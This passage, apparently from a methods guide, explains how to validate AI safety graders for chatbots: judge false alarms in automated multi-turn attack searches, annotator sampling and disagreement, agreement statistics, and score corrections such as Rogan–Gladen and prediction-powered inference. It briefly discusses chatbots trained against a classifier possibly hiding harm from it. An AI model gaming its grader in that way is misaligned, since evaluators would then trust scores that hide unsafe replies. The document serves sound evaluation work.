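A chatbot can therefore fail this test without saying anything harmful. If it gives six safe replies and two of them lecture the user, its average safety score is 2.67, below the required 2.8. Part of the rise from 12.6% to 55.6% may reflect less lecturing rather than fewer harmful replies.

Another result from Hu and colleagues suggests that style is not the main explanation. They also counted a conversation as a failure only when a reply scored below 0, which the judge's instructions reserve for harmful content. On this measure, the estimated share of conversations that get through ten exchanges without a failure rose from 9% to 80%. A preference for polite refusals can't explain that rise, but the judge was still GPT-5-nano, so the replies could contain harm that it can't recognize.

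To check the judge, GPT-5-nano, three people labelled each of 200 conversations. The judge agreed with them on 89% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, almost as often as they agreed with each other (91%). But the 89% covers all the conversations, and training could have made the judge less accurate only on those from the trained chatbot. If half of the conversations came from that chatbot, and all 22 disagreements were failures by it that the judge had passed, the chatbot's measured pass rate would be 22 points too high. About half of its 43-point gain would still be real.

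Hu and colleagues also tested the smaller chatbot on SafeMT, a multi-turn benchmark built by another group. The share of successful attacks fell at every conversation length, but it fell less in longer conversations.

| Length of conversation | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 exchanges | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 exchanges | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 exchanges | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
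| 8 exchanges | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

The training clearly helped on conversations that the team had not designed. But a developer who reported only the result for two exchanges would have overstated the benefit for users who have long conversations.

### When the test is tuned to the judge

Optimization can also make a chatbot look less safe than it is. If an evaluator uses the judge's verdicts to search for conversations in which the chatbot fails, the search will turn up the judge's false alarms along with real failures.

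*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp et al., 2026) used such a search to test eight chatbots as mental health counsellors. GPT-4o mini played the client, judged the counsellor's replies, and revised the client's strategy based on its own verdicts. The search looked for 28 kinds of harm, such as gaslighting the client or making them dependent on the counsellor. It could revise each attempt up to five times, and stopped as soon as the judge rated the harm's severity at least 2 out of 5.

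Before any revisions, between 52.9% and 87.3% of attempts succeeded, depending on the chatbot. After the search, the range was 91.4% to 99.7%. Some of that increase must be real, since a persistent client has more chances to find a weakness. But if the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations and its errors are independent, a harmless chatbot would have a 47% chance of failing at least once in six attempts (1 − 0.9⁶). The true figure could be higher, because the judge's feedback steers the search toward whatever the judge flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* described a similar build-up of false flags in attacks that sample many replies.

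The judge's error rate may be much higher than 10%. Two counselling experts each read 100 dialogues from the benchmark, and Lee and colleagues left out those on which an expert was neutral. The reported percentages imply these counts:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful dialogues that the judge flagged | 75 of 82 | 63 of 67 |
| Harmless dialogues that the judge flagged | 5 of 9 | 14 of 23 |

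The judge flagged nearly all the harm, but its specificity was only 44% by one expert's labels and 39% by the other's. If these figures held for the whole test, a harmless chatbot would fail over half of the first attempts and almost all searches of six attempts. However, the counts are very small, and the sample may not be typical because it was chosen to cover every level of severity.

The low threshold probably contributes to these false alarms. The judge's scale labels a severity of 2 "Minimal Concern". In one example at this level, a client says colleagues are deliberately leaving them out of meetings. The counsellor acknowledges that exclusion hurts and gently asks whether there could be another explanation. Lee and colleagues classify this reply as mild gaslighting, but many people would consider it ordinary counselling.

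Lee and colleagues also had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assess the counsellors' replies, to check whether GPT-4o mini favoured OpenAI's chatbot. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this, but the two judges agreed on only 41% to 62% of the replies, depending on the chatbot. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences between the chatbots. Such differences could explain why agreement was higher for some chatbots than for others, but not why two judges disagree about the same reply. In each of those cases, at least one judge must be wrong.

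The search is still useful for finding problems. Most of the flagged dialogues in the sample were harmful according to both experts, so a developer who reads them will learn about real weaknesses. The final percentages are much less useful for comparing chatbots, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 started between 70.8% and 78.9% and all ended at 97.0%.

### Telling a real gain from a better score

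Training on a classifier can be worthwhile even if the classifier's score exaggerates the improvement. In the worked example, the true unsafe rate fell from 10% to 1.45%, which would be a large benefit to users. Human ratings also improved in Welbl and colleagues' study. The objection is only to measuring that benefit with the same classifier.

Human labels from before and after the change can settle this. For example, *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested a method that edits a language model to make it less harmful, and had two people label outputs that the safety classifier also labelled.

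| Unsafe outputs | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84 | 7 | 88 | 3 |
| Chinese | 86 | 5 | 90 | 3 |

People found a larger improvement than the classifier did. If the editing had only hidden the harm from the classifier, the human count would have stayed well above the classifier's. The same comparison would work for a chatbot trained against a grader, though this study did not test that.

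A second grader that played no part in the training can also give a warning. Suppose both graders catch 90% of unsafe replies and their misses are independent. Before training, each would flag 9% of replies. Afterwards, the first would flag 0.45% and the second 1.3%. If the second grader tends to miss some of the same replies as the first, the gap between the two rates will be smaller.

The human check works only if people read replies that the grader passed. If the trained chatbot in the worked example gave 10,000 replies, the grader would flag 45 and pass 9,955, including 100 unsafe ones. People who read only the 45 flagged replies would agree with the grader about all of them and find none of the 100 unsafe ones it passed.

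## How to check a grader against human judgement

An evaluator can check a grader by having people label some of the conversations the grader judged, then comparing their labels with its verdicts. The choice of conversations largely determines which errors the check can find.

### Which conversations to label

The sample that people review has to include replies that the grader passed. If they read only the flagged replies, they can measure the grader's precision but won't find the unsafe replies it missed.

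A small random sample of the replies the grader passed isn't enough to show how many unsafe ones it missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, the grader caught 45 unsafe ones and passed 917 replies, 5 of them unsafe. A sample of 100 of the 917 would contain about 0.5 unsafe replies on average, so people would probably find none. When a random sample of n items contains no unsafe ones, the true share could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 100 replies that is 3%, or 27 missed replies among the 917, so the grader's sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 100%. If people read 300 and found nothing, the lower limit would rise to 83%.

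An evaluator can learn more from the same amount of reading by including more replies that are likely to be unsafe, such as those that scored just below the cut-off or that an unrelated grader flagged. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example from software. If 2% of items are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, one miss changes it by 2.5 points. The evaluator has to record how likely each reply was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly, or the results will apply only to the sample and not to the chatbot's replies as a whole.

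Some datasets exclude harmful conversations before anyone starts labelling. *AICompanionBench* (2026), a collection of real conversations with AI companions, used a language model to select the potentially unsafe ones for labelling. The dataset therefore can't show whether a grader detects the kinds of harm that the screening model overlooked.

The sample should also include every chatbot under test, because a grader's errors can differ from one chatbot to another. Spring Health, a mental health company, checked this for VERA-MH, its benchmark for how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and LLM judges rate 90 simulated conversations, 30 with each of three chatbots, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

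The GPT-4o judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus (alpha) was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The difference may be partly because the judge was grading replies from its own model. But the clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o, and during practice their ratings were less consistent for chatbots with longer, more complex replies. An evaluator who checked the judge only on GPT-4o would have overestimated its agreement with the clinicians on Gemini 3.

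Length needs the same treatment, and few published checks cover long conversations. Bentley and colleagues stopped theirs at 20 turns. Areias and colleagues studied a safety layer for mental health chatbots and found no significant difference in how well it detected risk across conversations of up to 10 turns, 11 to 18, and 19 or more. This is reassuring, but it does not establish that the error rates are equal.

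A grader's agreement with people also varies by kind of harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked judges to choose the safer of two single-turn replies. The judges agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time overall, but none reached 60% on self-harm. A check with few self-harm examples would therefore overstate how well such a judge grades a mental health chatbot.

### What the annotators see

Annotators should not know which chatbot they are reading or what the grader decided. To find out whether the chatbot's score is right, they also have to read the whole conversation, even if the grader read only the last request and reply. If they read only those two messages too, the check measures how well the grader handles its input. For example, both the annotators and the grader would probably pass the note to the gym, and so agree, without having seen the earlier messages.

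Human labellers should also judge the same thing as the grader. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, twelve people labelled whole dialogues. A dialogue could be unsafe because of the user's message even if the chatbot properly refused, so a group of LLM judges decided whether the replies in unsafe dialogues were harmful. Testing a grader of replies on those dialogues therefore partly measures its agreement with other language models, even though people labelled the data.

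The choice of annotators can matter as much as their instructions. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents an unusually large number of ratings for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The conversations have at most five turns, and annotators rated the last reply. In one part of the dataset, the same 123 people in the United States, chosen to vary in age and ethnicity, rated all 350 conversations. The researchers later excluded 19 of these annotators for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

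Safety experts who write guidelines for annotators also labelled the 350 conversations. They disagreed with the majority of the other raters on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority labelled them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%, so the experts' unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher. A grader that matched the experts perfectly would have only 66% accuracy when measured against the majority's labels, and would seem far too strict.

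Experts know the policy and may notice risks that others miss, but ordinary raters are more like the people who use chatbots. Neither group is simply correct, but an evaluator can at least say whose judgement the grader is supposed to match.

In the dataset, annotators took a median of two minutes to read a conversation and answer all the safety questions. At that speed, three people could each label 300 short conversations in a combined 30 hours of work, though longer conversations would take more time.

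### What to do when annotators disagree

Most studies reduce several people's labels to one. Suppose a third of the public would consider a reply unsafe. If three random people label it, a majority will call it unsafe 26% of the time, and at least one will do so 70% of the time. The reference label therefore depends on who labels the reply and on the rule for combining their labels.

MindGuard's test set, where the majority of three psychologists decided each label, shows how much the rule can matter. Farinhas and colleagues report that the three were unanimous on 94.4% of the 1,134 messages, which sounds excellent. But they split on the other 64 or so, more than the 42 that ended up with an unsafe label. Assuming that nearly all the splits were between safe and unsafe, the published agreement figures imply roughly these unsafe rates:

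| Rule for calling a message unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| All three psychologists flag it | 2% |
| At least two flag it (the rule used) | 3.7% |
| At least one flags it | 8% |

A classifier that catches every message that at least one person flagged would look oversensitive under the majority rule, because more than half of its flags would count as false.

Areias and colleagues chose the third rule because missing a crisis can lead to a death. Five psychologists labelled the conversations of 60 simulated patients, and three labelled each of the others. The rule is stricter when there are more annotators. If each psychologist independently has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless message, at least one of three will flag it 14% of the time, and at least one of five 23% of the time.

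Keeping each psychologist's label separate in the main analysis avoided part of this problem. A message that two of three psychologists flag can then count as two-thirds unsafe, and the analysis can allow for some being stricter than others.

Separate labels also let readers see what people disagree about. The psychologists in Areias and colleagues' study usually agreed on whether a conversation contained a risk, and in most conversations they first flagged it at the same turn. When they chose different turns, the gap was about two turns on average. Much of this disagreement is about timing, but an evaluator who scores individual turns would count it as disagreement about safety.

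With more than a hundred raters per conversation, researchers can also compare a language model with a whole population. Movva, Koh and Pierson did this with the DICES ratings in *Annotation Alignment* (2024), a study cited in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). *SimBench* (2025) uses another part of DICES, with 990 conversations and raters from the United States and India, to test whether models can simulate how people answer. Simulating people's answers is a different skill from giving the majority's label. If 40% of people consider a reply unsafe, a grader that labels it "safe" matches the majority but doesn't show that many people disagree.

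### Agreement when harm is rare

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. When most items are safe, this share is high even if the raters hardly agree about which ones are unsafe. Several statistics are meant to correct for chance agreement, but they define chance differently.

Suppose two people each flag 40 of 1,000 turns, and 20 of the turns they flag are the same. They agree on those 20 and on the 940 that both consider safe, so their raw agreement is 96%, even though each person flagged only half of the turns the other did.

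Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random but kept their own rate of flagging, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_e = 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923, which is high because two people who rarely flag anything will mostly agree by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.48.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. If D_o is the observed share of disagreements and D_e is the share expected from randomly pairing all the labels that the raters gave, then

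α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

In the example, D_o is 0.04 and D_e is 0.077, so alpha is also 0.48. Alpha is useful for larger studies because it works with any number of raters and doesn't require everyone to label every item.

Gwet's AC1 has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, it is

p_e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of items that the raters flag. For π = 0.04 this is only 0.077, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or 0.96. When unsafe items become rarer, the estimate of chance agreement rises in kappa and falls in AC1.

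The table adds two variations. In one, a grader that never flags anything replaces the second person. In the other, unsafe turns are ten times as common, but the two people still disagree on 40 turns.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each flags 40, 20 in common | 96% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| One person flags 40, the grader flags none | 96% | 0 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Each flags 400, 380 in common | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

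Raw agreement and AC1 do not distinguish a second careful reader from a grader that gives every reply the same label. Kappa and alpha do, but they are hard to compare between datasets, because the same number of disagreements can give 0.48 in one dataset and 0.92 in another. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, the GPT-4o judge agreed closely with people on whether replies were relevant, but kappa was only 0.63 because nearly all the replies were relevant.

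The two mental health studies show the same pattern in conversations with simulated patients. The raw agreement in this table, the AC1 for MindGuard, and the first two shares of unsafe ratings are calculated from the published figures.

| | Rated unsafe | Raw agreement between pairs | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard test set, messages | about 4% | about 96% | 0.57 | about 0.96 |
| Areias and colleagues, messages | about 14% | about 90% | 0.60 | 0.88 |
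| Areias and colleagues, conversations | 75% | about 86% | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The last row has the highest agreement by alpha and the lowest by AC1. The two statistics nearly coincide for whole conversations because all three categories (safe, self-harm and harm to others) are common, but they differ widely for single messages. Farinhas and colleagues attribute their alpha of 0.57 to the rarity of unsafe messages. They are right, but about half of the unsafe labels were not unanimous, so the alpha also reflects real uncertainty about the messages that matter most.

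The choice of statistic can change which group of raters looks most consistent. In DICES, Latine raters agreed with each other most by a chance-corrected measure, while white raters agreed most by the average share who chose the most popular answer.

No single statistic is enough, so an evaluator should publish the number of items flagged by both the grader and the human raters, by the grader alone, by the humans alone, and by neither. Readers can then calculate any of these statistics and see how many unsafe items the grader missed, which they can't tell from any of the statistics.

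### As good as another person

Because people disagree, it seems unfair to expect a grader to match them perfectly. Many studies therefore test whether the grader agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, compared human labels with those of Llama Guard 3, which they used to grade chatbots before and after safety training. They collected replies from ten models to 1,000 single-turn requests from Egida, their dataset of dangerous requests. Five of the researchers labelled the replies, with three labelling each one. When replies they marked as uncertain were excluded, Llama Guard 3's labels matched theirs 77.67% of the time on average, while they agreed with each other 75.48% of the time. They conclude that Llama Guard is a reliable judge.

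It is unclear what the 75.48% measures. If it is the average agreement between two people, Llama Guard did slightly better than a person. If it is the share of replies on which all three people agreed, Llama Guard did worse than a person, because two people would have agreed about 84% of the time. That figure is higher because two of the three still agree whenever there is a split.

Leaving out the uncertain labels probably raised agreement as well. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also report an agreement of 70.08% for the two women, although neither individually fell below 74.22%. The lower figure may include the uncertain labels. A grader's verdict is most open to dispute in those cases, and the chatbot's score includes them.

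A grader can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being any good. Suppose two people each flag 20 of 100 replies, with 8 in common. They agree on 76 replies, while a grader that flags nothing agrees with each of them on 80.

The first version of VERA-MH's judge appeared to agree with clinicians more than they agreed with each other, but it was useless for finding dangerous replies. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that the judge matched the clinicians' ratings between 41% and 60% of the time, depending on the aspect of safety, while the clinicians matched each other only 36% to 48% of the time. But the judge gave the top rating, "Best Practice", in 88% of cases, compared with 46% for the clinicians. The clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour "Actively Damaging" 7% of the time, and the judge never did.

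*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, using a modest number of labelled examples. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, the procedure sometimes supported replacing them.

Their test is meant for data in which the same people label every item, as in the part of DICES with 350 conversations. It doesn't suit studies that rotate their annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to these:

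1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repetition.
2. For each item, draw a fixed number of human labels.
3. Replace one of those labels with the model's.
4. Compare the agreement among the labels before and after the replacement.
5. Repeat this many times. The model passes if the replacement does not reduce agreement by more than a small margin, allowing for random error.

About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the tests on real data.

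The choice of agreement statistic matters here too. In the example with 1,000 turns, replacing the second person with a grader that flags nothing leaves raw agreement at 96% but lowers kappa from 0.48 to 0. The grader would therefore pass a check based on raw agreement and fail one based on kappa.

Passing also means only that the model is about as good as one member of that panel, which is a low standard if the panelists are hurried or untrained. A sample of 100 messages like those in MindGuard's test set would include about four unsafe ones, too few to estimate how often the model misses harm.

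### Good agreement can leave many misses

Bentley and colleagues' later check of VERA-MH is one of the most careful for a grader of whole conversations. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations, three to each conversation, without knowing which chatbot was in it. The clinicians and the automated judges used the same 30-item form, which covered five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help.

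| | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o judge with clinicians' consensus | 0.81 |
| Four LLM judges with each other | 0.78 |
| Same judge, repeated five times | 0.92 to 0.98 |

All four judges had an alpha of 0.77 or more with the consensus. The GPT-4o judge also did well on an informal version of the replacement test. When Bentley and colleagues treated it as an extra clinician, agreement in the group hardly changed, from 0.77 to 0.76.

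However, the judges matched only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of "High Potential for Harm", the worst category. Judges can therefore miss about a fifth of the most serious failures even with an alpha of 0.81. Clinicians would also have disagreed about some of the cases the judges missed, since their most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

The results justify using the judge to compare chatbots' scores on this form, but not treating a single "safe" verdict as proof. They come from conversations based on only ten simulated patients, and all the clinicians worked for the company that made the benchmark. Bentley and colleagues also note that they checked an earlier version of it. *VERA-MH* (2026), a May paper about the benchmark, cites their figures as grounds for trusting its judge, but a revised form or judge needs its own check.

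The check of DialogGuard supports weaker conclusions about scores. DialogGuard is a tool that uses LLM judges to look for five kinds of psychosocial harm, including manipulation and insults. In *DialogGuard*, Luo and Laban (2026) tested it on single replies that people had already labelled for another dataset. They chose 200 harmful and 200 harmless replies for each kind of harm. With DeepSeek as the judge, their preferred method, in which a second model reviews the first model's verdict, was 80% accurate on manipulation.

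The first version of *DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) also gives precision and recall, which imply that the method caught 94% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones. If a chatbot manipulated its users in 5% of replies and the error rates stayed the same, the method would flag 37% of replies, and only one flag in eight would be correct. A sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies is an efficient way to measure both error rates, but accuracy on such a sample is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use.

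### More than one defensible label

Even careful annotators disagree on some cases, because the rules allow more than one answer. One example from C-SafeQA is an accurate translation of a sentence praising smoking.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how ambiguous items affect the choice of a judge. Most checks force annotators to pick a single label for each item. People and language models may resolve the same ambiguity differently, and these checks then count the difference as an error. They found that the judge that did best under one way of collecting and comparing ratings could be among the worst under another.

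Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 replies are ambiguous, and people who have to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" call all 20 safe. Judge A also calls them safe but makes 5 clear mistakes on the other 80. Judge B calls the 20 unsafe but makes no mistakes on the rest.

| | Correct if people choose one label | Correct if any defensible label counts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 95% |
| Judge B | 80% | 100% |

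Judge B is better at recognizing clear cases, but an evaluator using an ordinary check would choose Judge A. To avoid this, the evaluator can let annotators select every label they could defend.

The choice between the judges still affects the chatbot's score. Judge B flags 20 more replies for being ambiguous, which raises the measured unsafe rate by 20 percentage points. An evaluator could report a range instead of a single rate, from the share of replies that are clearly unsafe to the share that someone could reasonably call unsafe. Two chatbots whose ranges overlap may differ only in how many ambiguous replies they give.

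### When the human labels are not independent

Human labels are a useful reference because people can notice what the grader misses. Some common procedures weaken this advantage.

The most direct way to check a grader is to show annotators its verdicts. For AICompanionBench, one annotator first labelled the conversations alone. Six models from the Llama and Qwen families also labelled them, and kappa between the annotator's labels and the models' combined predictions was 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels while seeing the predictions, and the revised labels became the reference.

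Some of the changes probably corrected mistakes. But the models could only flag conversations where they disagreed with the person, so any harm that both the person and the models missed stayed labelled safe. The revised labels also favour graders that resemble those six models. This affects one of the outside tests of CompanionGuard, which is itself a fine-tuned Llama model.

Asking experts whether they agree with a verdict has the same weakness. Twelve practitioners, including clinical psychologists, tried out DialogGuard by reading its scores and explanations, and one commented that the evaluations "mostly match what I'd flag in supervision". Luo and Laban present this as a study of whether the tool is useful. It is evidence of usefulness but not of the judge's accuracy, because the practitioners did not record their own verdicts before seeing the judge's.

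It is harder to avoid giving human annotators the same policy as the grader. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled a sample of 3,000 outputs balanced across languages, models and kinds of harm. Their guidelines mirrored the instructions given to the judge, GPT-4o, including the definitions and examples. The average kappa between the annotators and the judge was 0.64.

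This is a fair test of whether GPT-4o applies those instructions as people do, but not of whether the instructions are right, because annotators who follow them will also miss whatever the instructions leave out. The same applies to the form that Bentley and colleagues gave to both clinicians and judges.

An evaluator can test the policy separately by having a few people with relevant experience judge some conversations before they read the policy. A psychologist might object that a reply would make a frightened person stop talking, even though it meets every item on the form. Such objections identify harm that the grader's score leaves out, but they do not count as grader errors.

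A model can help find mistakes in human labels if the evaluator keeps the original labels. When the human labeller and the model disagree, a second person can choose between their labels without knowing which came from the model. That person should also review some conversations where the labels matched, since otherwise nobody will find the errors that the labeller and the model share.

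## How to correct scores and keep the grader independent

An evaluator can also use human labels to correct a chatbot's score. The corrected score estimates the unsafe rate that people would have found if they had judged every conversation.

### Working back from the measured rate

The earlier formula for a chatbot's measured unsafe rate, m, was

m = (1 − Sp) + p(Se + Sp − 1).

An evaluator who knows m and the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can find the true rate, p, by subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1:

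p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect screening test results. The judge in *SARSteer* had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%, so a measured rate of 17.9% becomes 0.042 / 0.847, or 5.0%.

The correction fails when an evaluator measures the error rates on one chatbot and applies them to another. The table applies a specificity of 86.3% to all three chatbots from the earlier example, although the real figure for the two that refuse briefly is 95%.

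| Chatbot | Measured | Corrected with 86.3% | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains its refusals | 17.9% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Refuses briefly | 9.7% | −4.8% | 5% |
| Refuses briefly, twice as unsafe | 14.3% | 0.8% | 10% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the evaluator would at least notice a problem with the second chatbot's estimate. The 0.8% estimate is more dangerous because it looks excellent but belongs to the least safe of the three chatbots. Some evaluators also replace negative estimates with 0%, which removes the table's only sign of error.

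The grader's error rates therefore have to be measured on the chatbot whose score they correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) accepts using the same error rates for several models only with a justification, and recommends reporting how much the grader's quality differs between the models, with a confidence interval. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

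Checking for a difference takes a fair number of labels. With 100 human-labelled safe replies from each chatbot, an evaluator would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the gap between 86.3% and 95%. With 200 from each, the chance would be about 85%.

An evaluator who can't label outputs from every chatbot could report a range. If the grader's specificity on the brief chatbot is between 90% and 97%, the measured rate of 9.7% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0% to 7%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a more sophisticated method that builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and can let those rates vary by type of output.

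### How uncertain the corrected score is

Se and Sp are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels, and their errors carry over to the corrected score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for this. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, it rests on the standard error (SE), the typical size of the random error in the estimate:

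SE² = [m(1 − m)/N + (1 − p)²Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + p²Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here N is the number of replies the grader judged, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe replies that people labelled.

In the human check of the *SARSteer* judge, n₀ was 314 and n₁ was 186. If the judge graded 10,000 replies and flagged 17.9%, the corrected rate of 5.0% would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 9.4%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity on 314 safe replies, so grading even ten million replies would hardly narrow the range.

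If people had instead labelled 500 random replies from this chatbot and the evaluator had ignored the judge, the standard error would have been 1.0 point, less than half as large. Lee and colleagues work out when human labels alone are more precise than the corrected score. The table applies their condition to a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity that can grade an unlimited number of replies. It shows how high both must be for the corrected score to be more precise than the same number of human labels alone.

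| True unsafe rate | Sensitivity and specificity needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 20% | 89.0% |
| 5% | 95.8% |
| 1% | 99.0% |

The grader has to be better when the chatbot is safer. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks measure which reply people prefer, so they don't show how many safety classifiers would be good enough.

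In simulations with 1,000 graded items and 200 labelled ones, the corrected confidence interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, while the usual interval, which treats the judge as perfect, almost never did. The corrected intervals were also reliable on Chatbot Arena, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to tell two similar chatbots apart.

Choosing which replies to label can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between safe and unsafe replies. For the *SARSteer* judge, the rule gives about 13 safe replies for every unsafe one, because this judge rarely misses harm but often flags safe replies, so its specificity most needs a precise estimate. However, the evaluator doesn't know which replies are safe until people have read them, and choosing replies by the grader's verdict would distort both error rates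 unless the evaluator weights the results.

Lee and colleagues also suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and then combining the results. An evaluator could group conversations by number of turns, since a grader may make more mistakes late in a conversation. Each group needs enough labels of its own. Separate harm categories do too, because the correction requires estimates of how often the grader confuses each category with every other.

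### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require an estimate of sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator takes the grader's average over all the conversations and adds the average difference between the verdicts (human minus grader) on a labelled sample.

Suppose a grader judges 10,000 conversations and flags 9.0%. People label a random 400 of them.

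| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to people | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Safe according to people | 18 | 358 | 376 |
| Total | 38 | 362 | 400 |

In the sample, people found 6.0% of conversations unsafe and the grader flagged 9.5%, a difference of −3.5 points. The estimate for all 10,000 is therefore 9.0 − 3.5, or 5.5%.

Its variance (the square of its standard error) is the sum of two parts. The first is 0.09 × 0.91 / 10,000, from the grader's verdicts on the 10,000 conversations. The second is the variance of the human-minus-grader difference, divided by 400. This difference is 1 for the four conversations that only people flagged, −1 for the 18 that only the grader flagged, and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 22/400 − 0.035², or 0.054. Together the two parts give a standard error of 1.2 points. The 400 human labels alone also give a standard error of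 1.2 points, so the 10,000 automated verdicts have not made the estimate noticeably more precise.

The estimate is the human rate in the sample plus a correction for luck: 6.0 + (9.0 − 9.5). The grader flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the whole set, so the sample probably contains slightly too many unsafe conversations. But nearly half of the grader's flags are false, and part of the 0.5-point gap comes from an excess of false flags, so subtracting the whole gap corrects too much.

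The solution is to subtract only a part. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the formula for the best weight:

λ = Cov(human, grader) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(grader)],

where n is the number of labelled conversations and N the number of others that the grader judged. In the example λ is about 0.5, so the estimate becomes 6.0 − 0.25, or 5.75%, and the standard error falls to 0.9 points. The table compares the methods.

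| Method | Estimated unsafe rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 9.0% | 0.3 |
| 400 human labels alone | 6.0% | 1.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.4% | 1.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.5% | 1.2 |
| The same, with the best weight | 5.75% | 0.9 |

The uncorrected score has by far the smallest standard error, because standard error measures only random error, which is small in a sample of 10,000. A reader who saw "9.0%, plus or minus 0.6" would have no reason to suspect that the true rate is probably about 6%.

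Prediction-powered inference is also safer when the grader is not independent of the chatbot. In the earlier example, a company used one classifier as both gate and grader, and measured a rate of 0% when the true rate was 2.0%. On the replies that reach users, the classifier's sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%. The Rogan–Gladen formula is then undefined, because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is zero. If the evaluator used the 80% sensitivity measured before filtering, the formula would return 0%. With prediction-powered inference, people would find about 8 unsafe replies in a random sample of 400, and the estimate would be about 2%, with the classifier neither improving nor biasing it.

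This protection depends on labeling a new random sample of the conversations being scored. Suppose the chatbot with the 400 labels gets worse, and its true unsafe rate rises to 15%. The grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so it now flags 16.6% of conversations. If the evaluator reuses the old labels, prediction-powered inference gives 13.1%. The weighted version gives only 9.5%, because the unsafe rate from the old human labels still makes up about half of the estimate. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 15%.

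Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. However, the advantage lasts only while the grader's error rates stay fixed. An update that makes a chatbot less safe may also change how it writes, which would make old labels unreliable with either method.

### How many labels a grader can save

With the best weight, the 400 labels and the grader together are about as precise as 655 labels would be alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that there is a limit to this gain, however many conversations the grader judges. If ρ is the correlation between the human and grader verdicts, the grader can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

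1 / (1 − ρ²).

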